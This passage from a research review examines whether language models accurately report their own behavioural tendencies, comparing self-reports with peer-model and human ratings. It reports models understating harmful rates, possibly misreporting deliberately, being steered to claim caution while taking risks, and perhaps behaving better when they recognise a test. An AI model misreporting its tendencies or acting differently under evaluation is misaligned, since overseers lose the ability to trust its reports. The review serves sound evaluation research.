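An engineer can use the better forecaster regardless of where its skill comes from. But the result shows only that this analyst did better than the agent, not that any peer would.

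The analyst also did not work with the models or read their conversations. It saw only a list of conditions and rates. Another agent that had watched the support agent deal with customers might notice what the rates leave out, such as the kind of customer insistence that makes the support agent give in. It might also be misled by a few striking conversations. Blandfort and Pawar's study does not test either possibility.

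In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) made a similar comparison using written descriptions. They took a model's choices on 90 either-or questions, such as whether a nation should help its own poor first or give aid wherever the need is greatest. They gave the list to other models and to the model itself, without telling it that the choices were its own. Each model wrote a 500-word description of whoever had made the choices. The researchers then put each description in the original model's prompt and checked how closely the model's choices on 110 different questions matched its usual ones.

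Models at first seemed to know something about themselves that other models did not. On a scale from 0 to 1, self-descriptions written without any list of choices scored 0.904, well above the 0.771 for other models' descriptions. In the controlled comparison, self-descriptions scored 0.781, and the remaining difference was well within the noise. When Babu and colleagues replaced the 90 questions with ones that models answer more consistently, the scores rose to 0.852 for self-descriptions and 0.846 for other models' descriptions.

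These scores measure whether a description leads a model to make the same choices, not whether the description is accurate. A model with no description scored 0.979, so every description pulled it away from its usual behaviour. The comparison of authors also rests on three models, but it agrees with the grid, and Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for self-trained models in their own test of behaviour in conversations.

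### How much there is to know

A model can't show self-knowledge on a behaviour that is the same in every model. If all models find law harder than geography, a model that forecasts this about itself has said nothing particular to itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour is specific to the model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. Suppose r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so the other models account for 36% (0.6²) of the variation in this model's measured rates. Only 81% (0.9²) of that variation is real, and the rest is measurement noise. The other models account for 0.36 / 0.81, or about 44%, of the real variation, and the remaining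 56% is specific to the model.

The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy and 0.10 for choosing points over the right answer. It was 0.62 for using a forbidden tool, 0.69 for passing a customer to a human, 0.76 for discrimination and about 0.97 for forbidden booking changes.

A model's failure to show self-knowledge therefore means more for discrimination or booking changes than for exam accuracy. In the first two, a model that knew its own tendencies could have done much better than a generic forecast, whereas in exam accuracy there was hardly anything specific to the model to know.

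Booking changes are also among the hardest behaviours to forecast. The model saw only how the episode began and had to predict whether it would break a rule at some point in a long exchange with a persistent customer. A poor forecast might come from not knowing how the exchange would go. The same problem affects the forbidden tool, the handovers to a human and the workplace scenarios. For booking changes, the final test also had only seven conditions, so each model's correlation is very uncertain.

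The discrimination evaluation is a fairer test, because the model sees everything that defines a case and has to make one decision. Its model-specific share is also high. Even so, forecasts about the model itself and forecasts about AI agents in general both scored +0.26 when the model could see the exact questions. There is less evidence here than for the exam tests, because the researchers had to drop five of the twelve entries due to noise.

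The share is an upper limit on what a model could report, because the model may be unable to put some of its stable peculiarities into words. The figures also depend on which other models are in the comparison, and adding a close relative of the model would lower them.

### A small signal that other models do not explain

The exact questions gave models some information that the average of other models lacked. To isolate it, Blandfort and Pawar removed the part of both the forecasts and the measured rates that the other models' behaviour could predict, then correlated what was left. The correlation was +0.12 (95% interval +0.05 to +0.20), and it was positive in 52 of 87 pairings of model and behaviour. For plain self-reports it was +0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

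Most of this signal came from discrimination (+0.15) and giving way under pushback (+0.21). The researchers had predicted the result for discrimination but not the one for pushback. This is the most encouraging result in the study for the support agent. But the signal may not be self-knowledge, because a model that is good at spotting which questions would trip up any AI could also add information that the average of these particular models had missed.

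Another experiment suggests a source for part of it. Blandfort and Pawar showed each of the smaller models the exact exam questions and asked it to forecast a named model's accuracy. The forecasts matched the forecaster's own accuracy (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). The forecaster seems to judge a question partly by working through it, so its own strengths and weaknesses affect its answer, whichever model it is forecasting. Its forecasts would then contain some information about itself, but the model doesn't use it as such. This pattern was found in the conditions used for tuning, and the related self-advantage on exam accuracy nearly vanished in the final test.

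Such an effect could help explain a result that seems to contradict the study. *Me, Myself, and π* found that models with no training in self-prediction predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

Its tasks all concern a particular prompt or response. In one, the model predicts the word at a given position in its upcoming answer, from the first to the tenth. In another, it predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. It also identifies which of five versions of a question led to a given response, and guesses a secret word from clues written by another copy of itself. A model can do well at these tasks because it processes the prompt in much the same way when predicting as when answering. None of the tasks requires the model to predict how often it does something across many situations, so the result doesn't conflict with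 a self-advantage of 0.02 on rates.

### The favourable bias

On the six behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models forecast rates 15 percentage points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general (95% interval 11 to 19). The gap was 9 points when models saw the exact questions.

Models did not give lower numbers for themselves on every question. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is creditable, they forecast rates 7 points higher for themselves than for AI agents in general. On discrimination, they forecast a difference between two groups of people, so neither direction was flattering, and their forecasts for themselves and for agents in general barely differed. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final results. They had predicted only that self-reports would fall below the true rates, which was correct.

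Asking about AI agents in general instead of asking for a self-report removes much of the bias but doesn't make every forecast more accurate, so whether an engineer should do it depends on the measure. Averaged over all nine behaviours, the general forecasts were 7 points too low and the self-reports 19 points too low. The general forecasts also had a higher correlation (+0.16 against +0.04), but their mean absolute error was slightly larger (27 points against 25). On choosing points over the right answer, for example, the general forecasts were 31 points too high, while the self-reports were only 2 points too low.

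A model might know its tendencies but be unwilling to admit them. The researchers tried to address this with a list experiment, a survey technique for sensitive subjects. Suppose you ask a model how many of four ordinary things it would do, and its answers average 2.1 over many runs. If you add giving up a correct answer to the list and the average rises to 2.5, the difference implies that the model would give up a correct answer 40% of the time, though it never had to say so directly.

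Forecasts made with the technique had an average correlation of 0.00 with the real rates across the six smaller models and four behaviours (95% interval −0.09 to +0.10). The technique had also used about half of all the calls made to collect forecasts, so the researchers did not extend it to the frontier models.

Asking in slang, and adding that models do this all the time, stopped one model's denials about the forbidden tool and gave a correlation of +0.47. The same wording failed on the other models tested. Asking models in which of two situations they would be more likely to do something helped more, with an average correlation of +0.22. That question doesn't require them to admit how often they do it.

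Explaining the test in more detail could make denial worse. When the researchers explicitly described the behaviour as picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 44% to 8%. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that some models suppress their answers, but that removing the suppression does not usually reveal self-knowledge. They accept that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting, since a model that consistently misreports would give the same answers as one that doesn't know.

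### Larger models

The study did not detect better self-reports from frontier models than from smaller ones. On the four behaviours where both groups varied enough to compare, the difference in correlation was +0.02, with a 95% interval of −0.12 to +0.17. That interval was too wide for Blandfort and Pawar to show, as they had hoped, that any improvement was smaller than 0.05. Across all twelve entries, higher exam accuracy correlated with better self-reports (+0.48). With so few models, this could easily be chance, but a larger study might find a real trend.

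Reasoning helped the frontier models GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro forecast their own behaviour from the exact questions, but it improved their forecasts about AI agents in general even more, so the improvement wasn't specific to self-prediction.

The correlation score also leaves out the cases in which frontier models' denials were right. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never blackmailed, leaked or let someone die in 24 workplace situations, each run 20 times. GPT-5.5 also denied that it would use the forbidden tool, and in the final test it never did. The researchers excluded these results because behaviour that never varies cannot be ranked. However, models that did use the tool made the same denial as GPT-5.5, so an engineer could not have told from the denial whether a model would use it. GPT-5.5 might also have recognised that it was in a test and behaved better than it otherwise would, which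 the study has no way to detect.

### Training that moves the target

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models their own rates by fine-tuning each on its measured rates, with mixed success. They chose a tendency that varies widely between models: how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". They then tested the models on 40 categories of behaviour not used in training. The correlation between a model's forecasts and its own tendency rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma-4-31B.

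The training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to forecast. Blandfort and Pawar warn that a fine-tuned model may partly describe the model it used to be. Qwen2.5-72B's results fit this warning, since its forecasts after training correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). Llama's behaviour changed most, by about 27 points on average, but its forecasts fitted the new behaviour (0.93) better than the old (0.74). Binder and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's forecasts fitted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour after they changed it.

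A change in behaviour can also make self-knowledge seem to improve when it has not. After fine-tuning, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour on discrimination rose by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more typical. The remaining gain of about 0.29 could be specific to Gemma, and there was no similar gain on exam accuracy or giving way under pushback.

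The researchers then repeated Binder and colleagues' training method with 30,000 examples of single answers. Llama's accuracy in predicting properties of its own next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reported rates was +0.18 before training and +0.19 after. Three other models showed the same pattern.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is because a model already computes something about its next answer when it reads a prompt, so training only has to connect that computation to the model's report. The computation may not contain a rate over many situations. Training could then only teach the model which number goes with which kind of question, which wouldn't help with new kinds. They offer this as a hypothesis and propose training a simple classifier to read a model's rates from its internal activity while it answers. If the classifier succeeded, it would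 show that the model has the information but fails to report it.

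## Questionnaires checked against behaviour and human raters

Blandfort and Pawar asked models for numerical forecasts, but many other researchers give models questionnaires, usually ones psychologists wrote for people. The model reads a statement such as "I hold to my answers when someone disagrees" and rates its agreement from 1 to 5, and the researchers average its ratings into a score. They then compare the score with what the model does in a task, or with ratings from people who have read its replies or talked to it.

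### What a questionnaire can show

*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) explains that psychologists who use such questionnaires with people assume that respondents know themselves fairly well and want their answers to match how they act, and that their scores predict their behaviour. Neither assumption automatically holds for a language model.

Averaging the answers can also make a habit of agreeing look like a moderate tendency. Suppose the support agent gives a 4 to the statement above and another 4 to "I change my answer when a customer objects". The second statement is scored in reverse, so its 4 becomes a 2 and the average is 3. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reviews earlier work in which models agreed with opposite statements in this way, and in which rewording a prompt could nearly reverse a model's profile.

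Comparing an agent's self-report with its behaviour can show how wrong the report is, and comparing it with human ratings can show whether outsiders see the agent the same way. If researchers also use the human ratings as the measure of accuracy, every disagreement counts against the agent, so they need other evidence that the raters are right. Most of these studies include no peer agents, so they can show an agent's errors about itself but not whether its peers would judge it more accurately.

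### Everyday working habits

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' self-reports about how they carry out everyday tasks. Eighteen models each did 86 tasks, such as planning a trip, three times. The agents could search the web, run code and question a simulated user.

The researchers classified the agents' behaviour on 23 axes. One axis is whether the agent asks the user questions before its first answer, after it, both, or not at all. Another is how it handles conflicting requirements from the user: some agents explain the conflict and offer an alternative, while others change a requirement without making this clear. A separate model labelled each record without being told which model had produced it. On a sample that three people had also labelled, its labels matched the majority's 84% of the time.

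Fourteen of the models then answered a multiple-choice question about their typical behaviour on each axis, ten times per question, with the options in a new order each time. On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common observed habit on 50.9% of the axes, compared with the 33.3% expected from random choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, at 34.8% (8 of 23 axes), and GPT-5.6 Terra did best, at 69.6% (16 of 23).

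Random choice is an easy baseline to beat. Pairs of models overlapped in behaviour by about 80% on average, so a generic report might have done about as well. The study did not include one.

The score also ignores how strong a habit is. If an agent searches the web before answering in 51% of tasks and after answering in 49%, naming the second habit is scored as completely wrong.

The models did have distinctive habits to report. Song and colleagues built a profile of each model from a tenth of the tasks and compared it with profiles built from the remaining tasks. The closest match was the same model 80% of the time. This suggests that an outsider with records of about nine tasks could learn a lot about how an agent works. But no outsider answered the questionnaire, so nobody knows whether one would have scored above 50.9%.

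### Whether people see the same agent

*Can LLM "Self-report"?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of chatbots' self-reported personalities with human perception. It used 500 chatbots built on GPT-4o, each with a personality described in its prompt, such as "extremely kind". Each chatbot filled in three questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Then 500 people each worked with one chatbot on a task such as travel planning or a practice job interview, and rated its personality.

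The three questionnaires agreed closely with each other, with average correlations of 0.85 to 0.88. The chatbots' own scores agreed much less with their users' ratings, with correlations of 0.58 for agreeableness and 0.20 to 0.33 for the other four traits.

These chatbots could answer the questionnaires by repeating their prompts, so the result mostly shows how far an assigned personality came through in conversation, which varied by task. For conscientiousness, the correlation between the chatbots' answers and the human ratings was 0.44 when the chatbot helped with problems in public service and −0.03 when it offered emotional support. These figures probably understate the agreement somewhat, because only one person rated each chatbot and individual impressions are noisy.

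Another weakness is that statements written for people may not suit a language model. A chatbot's answer to whether it loves surprise parties, for example, has little to do with its work. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. A statistical analysis then grouped 100 of the items into five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

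The models also answered each of 20 open-ended prompts five times. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies on the same five scales, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

The models described themselves very consistently. Scores from the first 15 runs correlated at .965 or more with scores from the last 15. But across the 25 models, self-ratings correlated with human ratings at only .09 on average (95% interval −.07 to .18). Verbosity was a partial exception at .40, about 71% of the maximum that noise in the ratings allowed.

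Contreras looked more closely at nine prominent models. Their self-ratings and human ratings were unrelated or inversely related on every scale except verbosity. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest case. Its answers put its guardedness 0.32 standard deviations below the average of the 25 models, while human raters put it 1.92 standard deviations above, the highest of the nine. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself the least guarded of the nine (−1.98), but human raters put it slightly above average (+0.27).

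Human misperception is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the human ratings and the models' self-ratings. The human raters often disagreed about the same reply, and an average of about 37 ratings per model is still fairly noisy. However, their ratings of the models correlated at .51 with those of the language-model raters, so the human ratings were not pure noise. Self-ratings also barely tracked features of the replies that a computer can count, such as disclaimers.

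The comparison puts self-raters at a disadvantage because it depends on how models rank against each other. Suppose one model uses "often" to mean half of its replies and another uses it to mean a tenth. Both could describe themselves correctly and still be ranked in the wrong order. Human raters judge replies from different models by the same standard, whereas a model answering questions about itself has no replies from other models to compare with its own.

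The models' self-reports also depended on the form of the question. Some of Contreras's items asked for agreement with a general statement, while others described a scenario and asked the model to choose a response. For the same tendency, the models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.067.

Self-ratings of responsiveness agreed much more closely with the language-model raters' scores (.53) than with the human raters' (.18). An agent that reviews another agent may therefore share that agent's mistaken view of itself.

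### Broad traits and particular acts

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether personality scores predicted behaviour in 12 models. The models answered questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, and completed tasks adapted from psychology. In one, the Columbia Card Task, a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards win points and bad cards lose them. Other tasks measured stereotyping, honesty about confidence, and sycophancy (whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after reading a user's contrary opinion).

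Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, close to the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one that followed the human pattern clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

Han and colleagues also tried to change the models' personalities with prompts. Telling a model to be agreeable sharply raised its self-rated agreeableness but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy. Instructions that name a particular behaviour can also fail. When Song and colleagues told Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest behaviour on each axis, the average frequency of those behaviours rose from 3.6% to only 23.0%. The model almost always used decorative symbols heavily when told to, but an instruction to cite sources throughout an answer hardly changed how often it did so.

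Comparing models with human patterns is a harsh test of self-knowledge, because it looks for links between traits and acts that hold in people. Extraverted people tend to take more risks, but a talkative model may not. A model could therefore describe both its sociability and its appetite for risk correctly and still fail. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) also questions the behavioural tasks used in this kind of research, which often have no independent validation or closely resemble questionnaires themselves.

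Broad traits are a weak test even in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that they rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about .20. A trait such as conscientiousness summarises how someone acts across many situations, but any single act also depends heavily on the situation. Traits are better at predicting outcomes that build up over years. *Your LLM, Your Style* cites long-term research in which Big Five scores predicted mortality, divorce and occupational success.

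Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the researchers behind *The Personality Illusion*, therefore repeated the test with questions about particular acts. They based the questions on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which explains how people come to do a specific thing. According to the theory, people act on an intention, which depends on whether they think the act is a good idea (their attitude), whether they believe others expect it (the subjective norm), and whether they feel able to do it (perceived control).

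Each question specifies the act and its setting, as in "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". A Big Five question would ask only whether the respondent is a cautious person. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about .47.

### One conversation or two

Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on four tasks like those in the earlier study. They ran each model under 54 conditions, which varied its randomness settings, its standing instructions and the strategy that the questions described, such as avoiding losses or pursuing gains. They then correlated each model's self-reports with its behaviour across the conditions. Here too, the correlation does not measure whether a model accurately reports the overall level of its behaviour.

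The model either answered the questions and then did the task in the same conversation, or did each in a separate conversation. The table gives the correlation between self-report and behaviour in each set-up, then how well the self-reports matched across the two set-ups, and then how well the behaviour matched.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of self-reports | Consistency of behaviour |
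|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

Within one conversation, the average for honesty, sycophancy and the card game was +0.40, similar to the figures for people. Big Five scores reached at most +0.07 on the same tasks and set-up. This revises the conclusion of *The Personality Illusion*, because part of the failure it reported came from asking about broad traits.

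The average of +0.40 excludes stereotyping, and including it lowers the average to +0.25. Models gave more stereotyped answers in conditions where they stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a mismatch, because people's stated attitudes also match their automatic associations poorly. The theory concerns acts that people can choose, and people don't choose their automatic associations. Still, anyone who predicted stereotyping from the models' stated intentions would have got the direction wrong.

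Separating the conversations removed the agreement for most models. Only two of the 11, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across the pooled tasks. The correlation for Qwen's 235B model fell from +0.72 to −0.14.

On sycophancy, the task closest to the support agent's problem, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour fell to about zero. The models' self-reports stayed fairly similar between the two set-ups, but their behaviour changed. Qwen 235B's behaviour almost reversed, with a correlation of −0.96 between the set-ups. The questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour. A model that had just read about and rated a strategy tended to follow it, although nobody had told it to be consistent.

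An engineer who questions the support agent in one conversation wants to know how it will treat customers in others, so the separate-conversation figure is the relevant one. Because context is lost between conversations, the self-report cannot influence the later behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar's plain self-reports also concerned particular behaviours and did little better than chance, so asking a specific question is not enough to get an accurate self-report.

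The result for honesty is more encouraging, because the correlation remained at +0.53 in separate conversations, where the model could not follow its earlier answers. But Kocielnik and colleagues treat this finding as provisional because the design of the honesty questions prevented them from running one of their checks. They also note that a few models account for the remaining agreement.

They also gave the models stable identities, using 30 descriptions of fictional people. This made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three-quarters of the combinations of model and task. It did not restore the agreement between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it, and it lowered the correlation for honesty to +0.38. A consistent character can therefore make an agent's self-description more stable without making it more accurate.

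Even the agreement within one conversation is not evidence of privileged access, because another model that knew which strategy the questions described might have predicted the same shifts in behaviour.

### Separate directions inside the model

Comparing a model's answers with its actions can't show why the two differ. The prompts alone might cause the difference, since a questionnaire and a card game put a model in different situations. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this by making the same internal change to a model in both situations.

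They used activation steering. A model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, and steering adds a chosen list, called a direction, to those lists while the model runs. This changes the output in a chosen way, for example towards more risk.

The researchers steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one setting, the model answered questionnaires about its personality and willingness to take risks. In the other, it played the card game or decided how far to pump up a balloon that might burst. If a single disposition produced both the answers and the choices, steering that disposition should have changed both.

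The effect depended on where the direction came from. Directions derived from descriptions of risk-taking people or of broad personality types changed self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of 40 combinations of method, model and task. An effect counted as a change only if it was much larger than the effects of random directions of the same size.

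Directions built from the model's own riskier and safer choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, but their effects on self-reports were weak and inconsistent.

Directions built from task instructions, such as to flip as many cards as possible, changed both. But much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity, which can push a model towards larger numbers regardless of its risk preference. After the researchers removed these and similar cues, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, and it was no longer distinguishable from the effects of random directions. The directions based on the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect.

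The directions that changed self-reports were nearly at right angles to those that changed behaviour. A push along one therefore had almost no component along the other, and the researchers could combine them as they liked:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS, rescaled to a standard length

B is a direction that changes behaviour, and S is a direction that changes self-reports. The weight β ran from 0.3 to 0.7, and s was either +1 or −1. When s was +1, reported and actual risk-taking moved the same way in 91% of cases. When s was −1, they moved in opposite ways in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers could therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

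This may explain why persona prompts failed in the earlier work. Words about character may mainly affect the processing that produces a model's self-descriptions, and hardly affect the processing that produces its choices. The researchers found a similar pattern when they put the descriptions and instructions into prompts instead of steering the models, which is consistent with this explanation.

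Although researchers can move reports and behaviour separately, the two may still agree when nobody intervenes. The study does show that little inside these models forces a self-report to follow behaviour. There was some connection, since pushing the two in opposite directions reached the target 14 percentage points less often than pushing them in the same direction, but in Qwen2.5-7B there was no difference.

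Directions built from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. This suggests that these models may have separate tendencies in the card game and the balloon game, and no general appetite for risk. If so, a questionnaire item about risk-taking in general would have no correct answer, however well the model knew itself.

The separation may also be weaker after some kinds of training. Kocielnik and colleagues cite Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. The training changed both the models' choices and their self-descriptions, although the examples contained only choices. The steering study did not test models trained this way, and it covered single decisions rather than the long sequences of actions that agents carry out.

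## Experiments in which agents judge one another

Huang and Hadfi's study of observer agents supplies the peer reports that most questionnaire studies lack.

### Fifteen observers for one agent

Huang and Hadfi created 100 subject agents on GPT-4o. Each had a name, an age, a gender and a personality defined by a level from 1 to 6 on each of the Big Five traits. The prompt described each level with three adjectives, such as "timid", "silent" and "unsociable" for extraversion at level 2.

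Each subject had fifteen observers, also running on GPT-4o. Five played friends, five played relatives and five played people from work. GPT-4o also generated each pair's relationship, such as mentor and mentee, and five everyday situations for the pair to talk through. The observer opened each conversation, and the two took turns until both indicated that it was over.

The subject then rated how accurately each of 50 statements described it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each observer reread its conversations with the subject and rated the subject on the same statements. The researchers averaged the ratings for each trait, then averaged the fifteen observers' scores. They also collected 16 ratings from people, each of whom read five conversations and filled in the same questionnaire about the subject.

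The table shows how closely the ratings agreed, using a correlation that compares only the order in which they rank the subjects.

| Trait | Assigned level and self-rating | Assigned level and observers | Human rating and self-rating | Human rating and observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.97 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
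| Agreeableness | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Neuroticism | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The self-ratings almost reproduced the assigned levels. The observers recovered those levels fairly well from conversation without having seen them, except for openness. The observers agreed with human judgement better than the subjects did on three traits and about equally well on the other two. Huang and Hadfi repeated the work with Qwen2.5 and Llama-3, and across all three models the observers agreed with people better than the subjects did in 12 of 15 comparisons.

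The human ratings are a weak standard, however. With 16 of them, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.25, more than most of the gaps in the table. People also judged the subjects from conversations, as the observers did, while the subjects rated themselves without seeing any.

Adding observers improved agreement with the assigned levels up to about five to seven observers, and then made little difference. This is what one would expect if the observers make some errors individually and share others. For N observers:

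variance of the average's error = shared part + individual part / N

Averaging across five observers removes 80% of the individual part, and averaging across fifteen removes 93%. The shared part stays the same however many observers there are. It could be large here because the observers all ran on the same model and so are not independent.

Ratings also varied with the observer's relationship to the subject. Observers from work rated subjects slightly higher on conscientiousness than friends and relatives did, and relatives rated them higher on agreeableness than observers from work did. The subjects may have behaved differently at work, or the observers may have rated them as a colleague or a cousin typically would. The study can't separate these explanations because each observer rated only its own conversations. Having the work observers rate the family conversations would help separate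 them.

### The assigned personality and the actual behaviour

In the one case they published in detail, Huang and Hadfi gave a 29-year-old character called Ethan the lowest level of agreeableness. The agent playing Ethan rated its own agreeableness at 1.7, but its observers' average rating was 3.0, the middle of the scale.

In the published conversation, Ethan's mentor, Jacob, asks how to divide a project's resources. Ethan suggests sticking to what people are already doing, sharing the resources evenly and hoping for the best, then apologises for not being more help. When Jacob proposes checking in with the team, Ethan agrees, as long as it doesn't get complicated. His replies are unhelpful but polite, and Jacob rated Ethan's agreeableness at 2.8.

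Which rating of Ethan's agreeableness is more accurate depends on the standard. Ethan was assigned the lowest level, a rating of 1, so the self-rating is 0.7 points above the assigned level and the observers' rating is 2.0 points above it. But if Ethan's behaviour deserves about a 3, the observers are right and the self-rating is 1.3 points too low. Nobody counted Ethan's disagreeable acts, so the 3 depends on the observers' own judgement. The observers did not rate every trait near the middle, though. They gave Ethan 1.8 for openness, which was also assigned at the lowest level and shows in the conversation as an obvious distrust of anything new.

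The two ratings could differ because the prompts contained different information. Huang and Hadfi gave the subject the personality adjectives without the conversations, and gave the observers the conversations without the adjectives. Whether an agent was rating itself or another may therefore matter little. An outsider that saw only Ethan's instructions might also have answered 1.7, and the subject might have answered 3.0 after reading its own conversations. Testing those two combinations would show whether the subject had particular difficulty judging itself.

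Likewise, if the support agent's instructions tell it to stick to correct answers, it may answer "never" because it has read that instruction, regardless of what it does with customers. For a fair comparison, the agents being compared therefore need equal access to both the instructions and the transcripts.

Across all the subjects, observers rated agreeableness 0.91 points higher than the subjects did, and conscientiousness 0.39 points higher. The equivalent differences in people are small. The agents rated themselves less favourably than observers did, the opposite of the favourable bias that Blandfort and Pawar found. Huang and Hadfi suspect that training models to please users distorted the self-ratings. Ethan's case suggests that the training may have affected the behaviour instead. A model trained to be polite may stay fairly polite when a prompt tells it to be disagreeable, but still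 rate itself as disagreeable. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that a prompt to be agreeable changed self-ratings but not sycophancy.

### Strict and lenient raters

All of Huang and Hadfi's observers ran on the same model as the subject. When agents on different models rate each other, some are much more generous than others, so a rating partly reflects the rater's generosity.

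In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models as agents with a lasting memory and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. Szeider then asked every model to rate all 18 histories for signs of experience, from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). The averages below are calculated from Szeider's results.

| Model | Rating of its own histories | Average rating it gave the others' | Average rating its histories got from the others |
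|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| o3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.3 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 6.9 |

Models that rated themselves low tended to rate others low too. Across all pairings of rater and model, differences between raters accounted for about half of the variation in scores, and differences between the models' histories for a little under a third. Scores from different raters for the same histories correlated at only 0.23. Sonnet's 8.3 for itself is weak evidence of self-promotion, because Sonnet rated every model generously and the other models also gave its histories the highest scores. On average, models rated their own histories at 4.2 and each other's at 4.4, so they showed no general tendency to favour or disparage themselves.

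Grok was an exception, rating its own histories 1.0 and Sonnet's 9.3. The way Szeider collected the ratings may help explain this. After the tenth cycle, Szeider replaced the model running the agent, so the new model inherited the old one's history as if it were its own. Szeider then asked for an honest "self-report". Grok was therefore rating "itself" with Sonnet's memories when it answered 9.3. Szeider concludes that a model that normally denies having experience can be led to claim it. The ratings might have been different if the history had been presented as another agent's.

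The larger problem is that experience is not a behavioural tendency. Nobody can count how often it occurs, so nobody can check which ratings were right. Szeider's runs did reveal habits that would have made a better test. GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in all six of their runs, while Opus turned to philosophical questions about itself in all three of its runs. Each model could have been asked to predict what it and the others would do in the next run.

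One Gemini agent tried something similar on its own initiative. It predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability in complex systems, but it began by reading its stored description of itself. The agent described this in its notes as consistent with its nature, and it planned to predict only the general type of action next time. This is one prediction in one run, but it shows why someone other than the agent should score its forecasts.

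In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models answer 264 questions with known right answers from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each model then scored every answer from 1 to 10, including its own, with the names hidden. The average score from a model's eleven peers correlated at 0.904 with its accuracy, while the score it gave itself correlated at only 0.538.

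The comparison favours the peers, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that peers judge a model better than it judges itself. Each peer average combines eleven judges, which cancels many individual errors. The panels also consist of nearly the same judges, so a strict judge lowers almost every model's average by the same amount. Each self-score comes from a different judge, so differences in strictness directly affect the ranking, as they did with Contreras's self-ratings.

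Margalit and colleagues tested models on 420 questions that the models had written themselves. Models whose answers scored well gave lower scores to others (r = −0.685), so strong models' self-scores may understate their lead. Part of this pattern may arise because a strong model has weaker peers to judge. A fairer test would compare each self-score with the scores that the same judge gave to other models' answers. Adjusting for judges' strictness hardly changed the ranking by peer scores, as expected when all the models face nearly the same judges. The study also tests how models judge answers they can see, rather than how well they predict habits.

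A judge's strictness can change with context. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports low agreement between judges that rated the same answers on a five-point scale. When the judges also saw what other agents had said, some raised their rating of an identical answer and others lowered it. An engineer could check how strict a judge is by having it describe a few agents whose rates of a behaviour are already known.

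### Noticing what one has missed

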